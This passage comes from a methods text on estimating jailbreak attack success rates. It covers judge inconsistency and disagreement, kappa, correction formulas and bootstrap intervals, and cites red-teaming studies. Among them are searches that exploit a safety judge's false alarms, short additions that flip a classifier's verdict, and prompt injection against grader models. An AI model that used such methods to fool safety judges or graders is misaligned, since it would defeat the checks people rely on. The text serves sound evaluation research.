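This assumes that the judge's inconsistency on one response is independent of its inconsistency on the others. An unannounced update to the judge model would violate the assumption by changing many verdicts at once.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained a language model to write jailbreaks, using a judge's scores as the reward. They then sent 1,024 responses to that judge, gpt-oss-120b, two more times. Even at temperature 0, the two passes agreed on success or failure for only 92.9% of the responses. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for the overall rate. For the 100 responses of one run in the running example, the same inconsistency would give 1.9 points, far less than the 11 points between runs.

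A higher judge temperature makes verdicts less consistent. Monteuuis and colleagues used two sizes of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. They compared the success rate from a single verdict with a stricter rate that requires ten harmful verdicts in a row. The two rates were identical at judge temperature 0. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the success rate by 15 to 54 points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for a multi-turn attack under the ten-verdict rule.

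The paper's introduction instead describes this effect as an increase of up to 54 points in the single-verdict rate. The drop in the results section is more credible because it follows from the ten-verdict rule. If each successful response had a 90.6% chance of a harmful verdict on each call, the ten-verdict rate would fall from 86% to about 32%, while the single-verdict rate would fall only to about 78%.

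The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test set was probably very small. The paper gives two conflicting prompt counts, 10 and 1,000, and 10 is more plausible because the prompts are a subset of JailbreakBench's 100. With 10 prompts and five seeds, each rate would be based on 50 attempts.

As with the target model, temperature 0 makes the judge give its more likely verdict on each response. This can raise or lower a rate computed from one verdict per response. It also makes the result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate on borderline responses.

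### Scoring every response with several judges

To measure between-judge variation, the evaluator has each judge score all the stored responses and lists the resulting rates. In the running example, these are 44% for judge A, 31% for judge B and 53% for judge C. The judges should all use the same written definition of a harmful response. Otherwise, part of the spread comes from differences in their instructions.

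Gaps between real judges can be much larger than this. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and their majority vote was the reference. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given short instructions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. Gao doesn't report the last column, but it can be calculated from the published precision, recall and counts.

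| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | about 3% |

People labelled about 45% of the responses harmful. The same responses could yield a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The comparison favours the classifier, because the dataset was built to validate that classifier. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the language models, which have at most 7 billion parameters. Larger judges with better instructions might miss far fewer harmful responses.

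How often judges disagree also depends on the type of attack. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that tests models for vulnerabilities. They ran 25 categories of attack against three target models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored every response with both Garak's default judges, most of which search for fixed patterns of text, and the language model Grok-4.1. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one.

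The paper also puts intervals of up to ±33 points around the success rates and calls them confidence intervals. Their half-width is the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 disagreed with GPT-5.2, a second language model used as a reference. Replacing Grok-4.1 with GPT-5.2 could change the success rate by at most this share, and would change it that much only if all the disagreements went in the same direction. Unlike a confidence interval, such a range doesn't shrink as the number of prompts grows.

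### Why three judges give a range and not a confidence interval

The rates from judges A, B and C range from 31% to 53%. This sensitivity range shows how the result changes when the evaluator makes a different reasonable choice of judge. It has no coverage probability, because the three judges are not a random sample from a population. Evaluators choose judges that are well known, cheap or already installed, and several may share a base model or have been trained on similar labels.

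A t interval computed from the three rates assumes that the judges were drawn independently from a population of possible judges whose rates follow a normal distribution. No such population exists, so the interval of 43 ± 27 points, or about 15 to 70%, rests on a false assumption.

Adding a judge can only widen a sensitivity range or leave it unchanged, whereas adding runs or prompts usually narrows a confidence interval. Adding Gao's weakest judge to a panel would extend almost any range down towards zero, but evaluators would learn little about the attack. They should therefore choose the panel before seeing the success rates and set an entry requirement for judges, such as a minimum accuracy on human-labelled responses.

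### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two judges can report similar rates while flagging different responses, so the evaluator should also compare their verdicts one by one. Here is an invented breakdown for judges A and B over the 500 responses:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 130 | 90 |
| A: harmless | 25 | 255 |

They agree on 385 of the 500 responses, or 77%. Some of this agreement would occur even if their verdicts were unrelated. Judge A flags 44% and judge B 31%, so by chance both would flag 13.6% of responses and both would pass 38.6%, a total of 52.3% before rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

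$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.770-0.523}{1-0.523}\approx 0.52$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when almost all the responses are harmless. Suppose two judges each flag 5% of a well-defended model's responses and agree on 92% of all verdicts. Chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.16. When Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against a person's labels for 200 responses, a similar raw agreement of 93% gave a kappa of 0.85 because the labels were more evenly split.

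Kappa is uninformative when nearly every response belongs to the same class. Gao had two people check 80 harmful responses with added benign text. They agreed on 75, but nearly all the correct labels were "harmful", so Gao reported the raw agreement instead of kappa. An evaluator should give the table of counts along with kappa, since readers can calculate both kappa and raw agreement from it.

#### Judges can share a mistake

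Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures accuracy. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are wrong on 0.8% of responses. If they make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly but are all wrong on 20% of responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) studied four judges using 6,642 human-labelled responses to attacks and found that the judges shared mistakes. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The paper also tested each judge on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. If the mistakes were independent, a judge's accuracy on these responses would be about the same as on the full balanced set, but one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%.

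A majority vote among judges doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. In Erez and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of three language models matched the reference 88.1% of the time, while the best of the three alone matched it 89.3% of the time.

### Checking the verdicts against human labels

Only a comparison with reference labels can measure judge error. The procedure is as follows:

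1. Draw a random sample of the final responses from every run, including responses that the judge labelled harmless.
2. Show people the original request and the response, but hide the judge's verdict. Give them the same written definition of harm that the judge received.
3. Have at least two people label each response independently, and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Among the responses that people labelled harmful, find the share that the judge passed. This is the missed-harm rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the judge's sensitivity (the same quantity as recall).
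5. Among the responses that people labelled harmless, find the share that the judge flagged. This is the false-alarm rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the judge's specificity.

An evaluator may want to sample flagged responses more heavily when they are rare. The evaluator must then weight each label so that the sample represents all the responses. Without the weights, the judge's sensitivity will look too high and its specificity too low.

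The sample needs to be fairly large. If the judge flags 90 of 100 harmful responses, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity still runs from 83% to 94%.

Human annotators also make mistakes, and some judgements require expertise. In Gao's audit, two of the five disagreements arose because an opening refusal led one annotator to overlook the harmful text after it. The language models made the same mistake. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label 40 responses. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two component ratings, which cover whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. A single person labelled most of the remaining responses. Burzyński and colleagues, whose judges had to assess technical correctness, concluded that they would need human experts to be confident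 in the verdicts.

#### The same judge can be accurate or nearly useless

Published accuracy figures for the same judge can differ widely. HarmBench's classifier matched human labels on 90.1% of the responses in Gao's study. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy was as low as 45% on one target model's responses to requests without attack text, and the paper's four judges averaged only slightly better than chance.

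The selection of responses explains part of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that a fifth judge, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals that any judge can recognize and left many harmless responses that looked harmful. People labelled only 22% of the flagged responses harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages, but its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless.) For the accuracy test, the researchers drew a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would score 50%. The result shows that the four judges were poor at catching another judge's false alarms, but it doesn't give their accuracy over all the responses to an attack.

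*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much higher accuracy. Mu tested six published judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses to jailbreaks. The best method, which splits a harmful request into parts and scores each one, matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. HarmBench's classifier matched them on 88.3% of the first set. The second set contained no refusals, so the absence of refusals can't by itself explain the low accuracy that Schwinn and colleagues found. However, each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the six methods, and the team behind the first set had designed the best one.

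Mu's second set also shows how accuracy can mislead. Only 73 of its 330 responses were harmful, so a judge that labeled every response harmless would have been 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5% accuracy, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless.

### Correcting the success rate

Once the evaluator knows the sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, it is possible to correct the success rate. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share $Se$ of the harmful responses and a share $1-Sp$ of the harmless ones. The observed rate $p$ is therefore

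$$p=\theta\,Se+(1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for imperfect tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose judge A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. Its observed mean of 44% becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.44+0.85-1}{0.90+0.85-1}=\frac{0.29}{0.75}\approx 0.387$$

or about 39%. To check this, take 1,000 responses of which 387 are harmful. The judge flags about 348 of those and about 92 of the 613 harmless ones, for a total of 440.

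Gao proposes a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. For HarmBench's classifier, which misses few of them, it lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers the rate from 36% to 29%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Precision also changes with the share of harmful responses, so a value measured on one attack can be wrong for a weaker one.

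#### The correction widens the interval

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and their uncertainty belongs in the error bar. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes it. If people have labelled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses and the judge has scored $n$ independent responses, the variance is approximately

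$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

For judge A, the 500 verdicts provide about as much information as 200 independent ones because the prompts repeat across runs. With 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the uncorrected rate, and a 95% interval of about 27% to 50%. This interval accounts for the choice of prompts and the uncertainty in judge A's error rates, but it treats the five sets of templates as fixed.

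Lee and colleagues ran simulations using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals that didn't account for judge error almost never contained the true rate, except where missed harms and false alarms canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Estimating the rate from a random sample of human-labelled responses, without the judge, is sometimes more precise than using human labels to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues found that this would have been true for all seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction can be more precise only if both exceed about 85%, even with an unlimited supply of judged responses. Correcting Judge A, which has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, would be slightly more precise, with a variance about 15% lower than that of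 the human labels alone.

### When the error rates come from other responses

Many evaluators take a judge's error rates from an earlier validation study instead of labelling their own responses. The MLCommons benchmark shows how badly this can fail. Maple and colleagues report that their panel of judge models flagged 18.65% of the responses to attacks. Against human labels, the panel missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. They don't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction themselves, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

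$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.1865+0.621-1}{0.836+0.621-1}=\frac{-0.1925}{0.457}\approx -0.42$$

A success rate of −42% is impossible. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the judges would have flagged about 38% of the responses even if every one had been harmless, but they flagged only 18.65%. The published error rates therefore can't hold for the responses that the benchmark scored. As long as the judges flag harmful responses more often than harmless ones, their false-alarm rate on the benchmark can't have been above 18.65%.

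The error rates come from 859 human-labelled responses, based on 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 target models. The benchmark used 264 prompts and eight target models, and two of its attacks weren't in the labelled set. Maple and colleagues noticed that the human labels seemed to vary more with the target model than with the annotator.

Refusals may explain much of the discrepancy. A judge rarely flags a plain refusal, but a harmless story or a garbled translation is much harder to classify. If the labelled set contained mostly difficult responses and the benchmark contained many refusals, the false-alarm rate would be far lower on the benchmark. If the rate were 37.9% on difficult harmless responses and zero on refusals, at least half of the harmless responses would have to be refusals to fit the published total. The paper doesn't provide the breakdown needed to test this.

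Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise. They grade models relative to a reference model, which removes errors common to all the models, but they acknowledge that errors specific to one model or attack would remain.

Before applying a correction, an evaluator should check that the observed rate lies between the judge's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity. If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the corrected estimate is negative, and software that replaces negative estimates with zero would hide the problem and make the model look perfectly safe. Passing the check doesn't prove that the error rates apply to the attacked responses, because a smaller mismatch produces a plausible but wrong result. If judge A's specificity on those responses were 80% instead of 85%, the corrected rate would be 34% instead of 39%.

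These mistakes grow as the judge gets weaker, because the formula divides by $Se+Sp-1$, known as Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured an index of 0.09 for a judge marking one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 for the same judge marking another model's answers. On these questions, using the same error rates for both models could give a confident result in favour of the wrong one. An evaluator who tests several target models therefore needs human labels for each.

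### Prediction-powered estimates

With human labels for a random sample of the evaluation's own responses, there is a simpler correction that doesn't require the sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate over all the responses and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeded the human labels in the sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP}}=p-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat Y_i-Y_i)$$

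Here $\hat Y_i$ is the judge's verdict on response $i$ and $Y_i$ is the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

Suppose people label 200 of the 500 responses in the running example. They mark 79 as harmful, while judge A flags 90 of the same 200, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from judge A's rate of 44% on all 500 responses gives an estimate of 38.5%. The human labels alone would give 39.5%. The estimate is slightly lower because judge A happened to flag 45% of the sample, compared with 44% of the full set.

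If the 500 responses were independent, this estimate would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the human labels alone. The judge therefore adds some precision, but the human labels provide most of the information.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate if the human-labelled responses are a random subset of the same data. Their basic version calculates the first term from the unlabelled responses only. They also describe a refined version that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the verdicts are less informative.

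Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate because they consider the case where the labelled responses come from a different set than the one being evaluated. Suppose judge A's labelled responses came from a stronger attack that succeeded 70% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have flagged 67.5% of them, 2.5 points fewer than people did. The prediction-powered formula would add 2.5 points to the 44% and give 46.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 39%. But the Rogan–Gladen estimate has this advantage only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets, and the MLCommons figures show that the rates can differ.

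Prediction-powered inference is better than the Rogan–Gladen estimate when people have labelled a random sample of the responses being evaluated, because it remains valid even if the judge's error rates vary between attacks or target models. If only older labels are available, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is better, but it relies on error rates that nobody has checked for the new responses.

### When the judge also guides the search

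Judge error matters much more when the attack search uses the judge to compute fitness scores or decide when to stop. The search then favours any text that produces a response the judge labels harmful, whether or not the response is harmful. As a result, false positives can make up much of the final results even if they were uncommon among the candidates.

For example, suppose a search tries 20 candidates on a prompt and stops at the first response that the judge flags. Each response has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The chance that it flags any one response is

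$$0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.15=0.165$$

If the candidates are independent, the judge flags at least one of the 20 as harmful 97% of the time, so the evaluation would report a 97% success rate. But only 0.018/0.165, or 11%, of the flagged responses are harmful, so the true rate among the final responses is about 11%.

Correcting for the judge's usual error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't help, because it would turn 97% into about 110%, another impossible value. The 85% specificity applies to responses before the search selects among them. Among the final responses, the judge wrongly flagged nearly all the harmless ones, because the search stopped whenever the judge flagged a response.

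A genetic search repeats this selection in every generation, so a text that reliably triggers a false alarm leaves more descendants. Changing a verdict can take little optimization. Using the weights of HarmBench's classifier, Gao ran a search of at most 50 steps and found short additions that changed the verdict from harmful to harmless on 21 of 30 harmful responses. An attack search would instead push verdicts from harmless to harmful, which Gao didn't test.

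Schwinn and colleagues examined two attacks that can exploit a judge's false alarms. One uses the judge's scores to optimize the attack text, and the other, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. On one target model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before a correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The correction treats each success as if it depended on one flagged response, so it lowers the success rate too much when a prompt has several flagged responses, any of which might be harmful.

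They also found that people rated the responses no more harmful as the attacks progressed. Because people saw only flagged responses, this shows that a flagged response was no more likely to be harmful late in a search than early in it. The attacks could still have produced more flagged responses, and therefore more harmful ones.

Using other judges for the final scoring can reveal some of this exploitation. Burzyński and colleagues compared the judge that had provided their training reward with five others, which agreed with its verdicts on 77.7 to 89.6% of responses. Some of the disagreement comes from the training judge's own inconsistency, since it agreed with itself only 92.9% of the time. When the target was Gemma 4, most of the other judges counted more successes than the training judge, so there was no sign that training had exploited its leniency. When the target was gpt-oss-120b,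 all five counted fewer. That could be a sign of exploitation, but the training judge was the same model as the target and may have favoured its own writing.

The safest design uses a final judge that played no part in the search, preferably one from a different model family. That judge may still share the search judge's mistakes, so people should also label a random sample of the final responses. Labels on earlier generations or ordinary model outputs can't replace these, because those outputs haven't gone through the selection that concentrates false alarms.

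## Deciding what to combine and what to keep apart

The running example has three figures, all in percentage points. The standard error from the choice of prompts is 3.5, computed on rates averaged over the five runs. The standard error from the choice of random numbers is 5.0, which is the standard deviation of the run rates (11.1) divided by √5. The standard deviation of the three judges' rates also happens to be 11.1. An evaluator could report these figures separately or merge them into one error bar.

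### Adding the figures in quadrature

The usual way to merge them is addition in quadrature, which squares the figures, adds the squares and takes the square root. Before rounding the inputs, this gives

$$\sqrt{3.5^2+5.0^2+11.1^2}\approx 12.6$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 44% ± 25 points, or 19 to 69%.

Squaring gives the largest figure most of the weight. Judges account for 77% of the squared total, runs for 15% and prompts for 8%. Using ten times as many prompts (900 more) would reduce the prompt figure from 3.5 to 1.1, but the total only from 12.6 to about 12.2. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that more prompts would barely reduce it.

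The sum also depends on several assumptions. The errors have to be independent. If two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the sum of squares needs an extra term:

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

It is reasonable to treat prompts and random numbers as independent, since neither affects the choice of the other. The judge figure is more doubtful, because the sum treats the three judges as random draws from a population of judges.

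All three figures must also refer to the same quantity. Here that would be the average rate over similar prompts, new runs and the whole population of judges, but 44% is the rate for judge A alone. The average over the three judges is 42.7%. An evaluator who reported that average would divide the judge figure by √3, which reduces it to 6.4 and the total to about 8.8.

The multiplier of 1.96 assumes a normal distribution and well-measured standard errors, but three judges give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula, a standard approximation for this problem, raises the multiplier to about 3.0. The interval then becomes 44 ± 38, or 6 to 82%, so ± 25 is too narrow even if the judges are random draws.

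The prompt and run figures both include the prompt-by-run interaction, so their sum counts it twice. With the invented variances, removing the duplicate lowers the combined figure for prompts and runs from 6.1 to 5.9. The planning formula counts every interaction once and gave 12.4 for the same design with one judge drawn from many.

The overlap is much larger when each prompt has its own search, because the prompt figure already includes almost all of the search noise. Adding a run figure then counts that noise twice.

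### The case for separate figures

One argument for keeping the figures apart is that the prompt and run figures measure variation due to chance, while the judge figure measures how much the result depends on who decides what counts as harmful. This is a good reason to separate the judge figure from the other two, but a weaker reason to separate prompts from runs. A new attacker would bring different requests and run a new search, so anyone worried about such an attacker needs to know the combined effect of both sources of variation.

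Separate figures are also less useful if they have different units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, distinguishes variation from the choice of test items, from rerunning the evaluation, and from the wording and scoring method. It gets intervals for the choice of items by redrawing its 225 short scenarios 2,000 times, but for reruns it reports how often repeated answers agree. Readers can't work out from an agreement rate how far the overall score would move, so they can't compare the rate with the intervals or combine the two.

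#### Different remedies

Each source of uncertainty has its own remedy, and money spent on the wrong remedy is mostly wasted. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) shows how measuring the sources separately can guide spending. Its researchers collected each model's answers three times and had a panel of judge models grade each set three times. For every model, the standard deviation of the score was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large across new sets of answers as across regradings of the same set. They concluded that the budget was better spent on more answers than on more grading.

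They also computed the standard deviation over all nine gradings but warned against using it for a confidence interval, because gradings of the same answers are correlated. That figure alone would not have shown where to spend the money. This is a reason for evaluators to publish the separate components, but they can still print a total next to them.

#### Chosen judges

Another argument for reporting judge effects separately is that researchers choose judge models deliberately and generally don't want to generalize to a population of them. For this reason, Messing treats judge models as fixed but test items and instruction wordings as random. Under this approach, evaluators would report the effect of changing the judge beside the estimate, to show how sensitive the estimate is to that choice.

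*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with 30 variants of a judge that scores AI agents operating phones. The researchers computed intervals by resampling the 289 tasks while keeping all 30 variants. They also checked that their conclusions held when they left out any one judge model or judging method. They measured repeat-call variation separately by running each judge model three times on 100 recordings of agents at work. That variation had a standard deviation of at most 4 points, which wasn't enough to change their conclusions.

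Some evaluators do want to generalize to other judges, such as a regulator who might expect every company to use its own. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) show how hard this is in *Same Text, Different Numbers*. They had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models scoring higher overall than others, and 32% came from differences between models that varied by transcript.

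They then treated the seven models as draws from a larger population and asked how dependable the seven-model average was. The average ranked the transcripts reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but its level was dependable on only five. An attack success rate is a level, so it is harder to estimate reliably than a ranking. These were numerical scores of business conversations, and the percentages may not carry over to harmfulness verdicts. But if seven judges can be too few to estimate a level reliably, an interval based on three deserves little trust.

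#### Systematic error

Systematic errors, such as Judge A's strictness, do not average out, which is another reason to report separate figures. Barlow explains in *Systematic Errors*, a guide for physicists, that repeating a measurement with a systematic uncertainty gives the same result every time, so the repeats provide no distribution from which to calculate a probability.

Barlow also describes cases where a distribution does exist. A resistor sold as 100 ± 10 ohms keeps the same value in every measurement, but it came from a drawer of resistors whose values varied. Physicists can also calibrate an instrument in a separate experiment and ask how the calibration would vary if they repeated it. But an approximate theoretical calculation has no obvious set of alternatives to draw from, so putting a figure on its inaccuracy requires a subjective probability.

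Uncertainty about the judge can belong in either category, depending on whether people have labeled any responses. If people label a random sample, the evaluator can correct the success rate for judge A's errors, and the uncertainty in the correction is ordinary sampling uncertainty. Without labels, choosing between judges A, B and C is more like choosing between approximate theories. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, a text on statistics for physicists, notes that the division between statistical and systematic errors is often artificial, and that frequent calibration can turn a systematic error into a statistical one.

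NIST strongly recommends correcting for every recognized significant systematic effect, which leaves only the uncertainty of the correction to report. In the running example, the corrected rate was 39%, with a standard error of 5.7 points from the prompts and judge A's estimated error rates. The correction divides all differences between runs by 0.75, so the figure for variation between runs rises from 5.0 to 6.6 points. Added in quadrature, the two give about 8.7 points. They can be combined because the prompts, the estimated error rates and the runs could all have come out differently in another sample.

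#### Later studies that share a judge

The best argument for reporting separate figures is that they help people who later combine several studies. Suppose several teams evaluate the same attack on the same target model, each with its own prompts and runs, but all with judge A. Averaging their results reduces the uncertainty from prompts and runs but leaves the uncertainty from the judge unchanged.

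Particle physicists have a standard procedure for combining results that share an identical systematic error. The Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles and averages published measurements, explains in its *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) that one way is to average the results using only their statistical errors and then add the shared error once, in quadrature. The table applies this method to the running example and compares it with treating each team's 12.6 as independent.

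| Number of studies | Standard error with the judge shared | Standard error if all 12.6 were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 4.0 |

With ten studies, the mistake makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. Someone who has only the ten totals can't avoid the mistake.

Splitting the total into two parts is not always enough. If the ten teams all used the same 100 prompts, for example from a public benchmark, they would share the prompt uncertainty too. Only the run uncertainty would shrink, and the standard error would be 11.7. Calculating this requires separate figures for prompts, runs and judges. It also requires the judge's exact version and instructions, because two teams that give the same judge model different instructions don't share all its errors.

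### The case for one interval

There are also good arguments for combining the sources, because separate ranges can mislead a reader who checks them one at a time, even if each is correct. Suppose a company will release a model only if the attack success rate is below 60%. The interval for prompts is 37 to 51%, the t interval for runs is 30 to 58%, and the judges' rates range from 31 to 53%. A busy reader may conclude that the model passes because all three ranges lie below 60%. But an unusually successful set of runs can coincide with a strict judge, and the merged interval of 19 to 69% extends past 60%.

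Readers may also pick the figure they like best. A leaderboard or press summary with room for one error bar could easily report the ± 7 points from the prompts, which is the narrowest and most familiar. That interval would be about half as wide as one that also included variation between runs.

Measurement science has a tradition of reporting total uncertainty together with its components. Laboratories that calibrate instruments and reference weights commonly report one combined standard uncertainty, or a multiple of it. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* requires them to list all the components, describe in detail how they evaluated each one, and give the degrees of freedom where appropriate. (Degrees of freedom indicate how much data went into a standard deviation. A standard deviation from five runs has four.) Laboratories must also separate the components they estimated statistically from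 those they estimated by other means.

NIST also usually excludes from the total any uncertainty that depends on how a customer might use the result, such as possible damage to a calibrated weight while being shipped back. A laboratory that includes such a component for the customer's convenience has to say so clearly. Similarly, an evaluator who has settled on judge A as the standard can usually leave out the uncertainty that matters only to readers who might prefer judge B, and should say so clearly if it is included.

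These arguments are convincing for prompts and runs. The evaluator can treat both as random draws, and both matter for the success rate of a new search on similar requests. Their combined standard error is 6.1 points. The run part of it rests on only five runs, so 1.96 is again too small a multiplier. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives the effective degrees of freedom:

$$\nu=\frac{(3.5^2+5.0^2)^2}{\dfrac{3.5^4}{99}+\dfrac{5.0^4}{4}}\approx 9$$

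The multiplier for nine degrees of freedom is 2.26, so the interval is 44 ± 14, or about 30 to 58%. This is no wider than the interval for runs alone because a smaller multiplier offsets the larger standard error. The multiplier is smaller because the 100 prompts provide a much steadier estimate than the five runs. The formula is only an approximation, and coincidences like this are a reason not to rely on the interval's limits to the nearest percentage point.

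For the company with the 60% limit, the evaluator can give each judge's rate its own interval for prompts and runs. If judge C's rate is about as uncertain as judge A's, its interval is 39 to 67%. The model then passes under judge A but might fail under judge C. Separate intervals are more useful than a single interval of 19 to 69% because the company can see that its decision depends on the judge and can pay people to label some responses.

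### Redrawing runs and prompts together

Adding uncertainties in quadrature works for a plain average. For more complicated statistics, an evaluator can resample runs and prompts in the same bootstrap, which is called nested or multi-level resampling.

Gros and Gleave (2026) used this method in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* to study attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. The graders are the target models, and an attack succeeds when the grader accepts or favours a text that contains no real answer. Gros and Gleave wanted to know whether a grader would resist attacks better if it received the untrusted text as output from a software tool, which models are supposed to trust less than instructions.

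Their attack uses a language model rather than a genetic algorithm. In each of seven rounds, the model proposes an attack text and is shown how well it worked on 20 test items. They ran 18 searches for every combination of target model, task and message format, using three attacker models with six random seeds each. Each search had to find one text for all items, so chance variation in the search affected every item at once, as with shared templates. They then tested the best text from each search on 60 new items.

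To get an interval, they repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

1. Redraw the six searches of each attacker model, with replacement.
2. Redraw the 60 items, with replacement, and use the same items for every message format.
3. Recompute the average success rates and the differences between formats.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recomputed differences. It accounts for variation from new seeds and items but holds the three attacker models fixed, and Gros and Gleave state this condition.

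Success rates varied widely between searches. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, the average success rate was 28% with the ordinary format and 60% with the tool format, with standard deviations between searches of 36 and 39 points respectively. These standard deviations include differences between the attacker models. The 32-point difference between the formats had an interval of 13 to 50 points.

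Keeping the attackers fixed made the interval narrower. The reported half-width is 18 points, but pooling all 18 searches and using only the two standard deviations would give about 25. Part of the reduction comes from redrawing only six searches at a time, which makes the standard error about 9% too small. The rest probably reflects differences between the attacker models, which the interval is meant to exclude. Across 60 such comparisons, the tool format clearly increased the success rate in 29 and clearly reduced it in one.

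The scoring program is an example of a chosen factor in the same study. On one task, the graders give marks from 1 to 10 in double brackets. The original program reads the first bracketed number in the reply, which may be a number the grader quoted from the attack. With this program, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the ordinary format succeeded 81% of the time. When Gros and Gleave repeated the searches with a program that reads the last number, the rate was 1%. They report both sets of results. Redrawing seeds or items would not have produced the second figure, and an average of the two would describe neither program.

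#### In the running example

With judge A's verdicts in an array `Y` that has 100 rows for prompts and 5 columns for runs, the procedure is short:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n, s = Y.shape
means = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    p = rng.integers(n, size=n)
    r = rng.integers(s, size=s)
    means.append(Y[np.ix_(p, r)].mean())
low, high = np.percentile(means, [2.5, 97.5])
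```

Each repetition draws one set of prompts and applies it to all the redrawn runs, because the original runs shared their prompts. Drawing prompts separately for each run would wrongly treat each run as having its own test set, and the standard error would come out at about 4.9 instead of 5.8.

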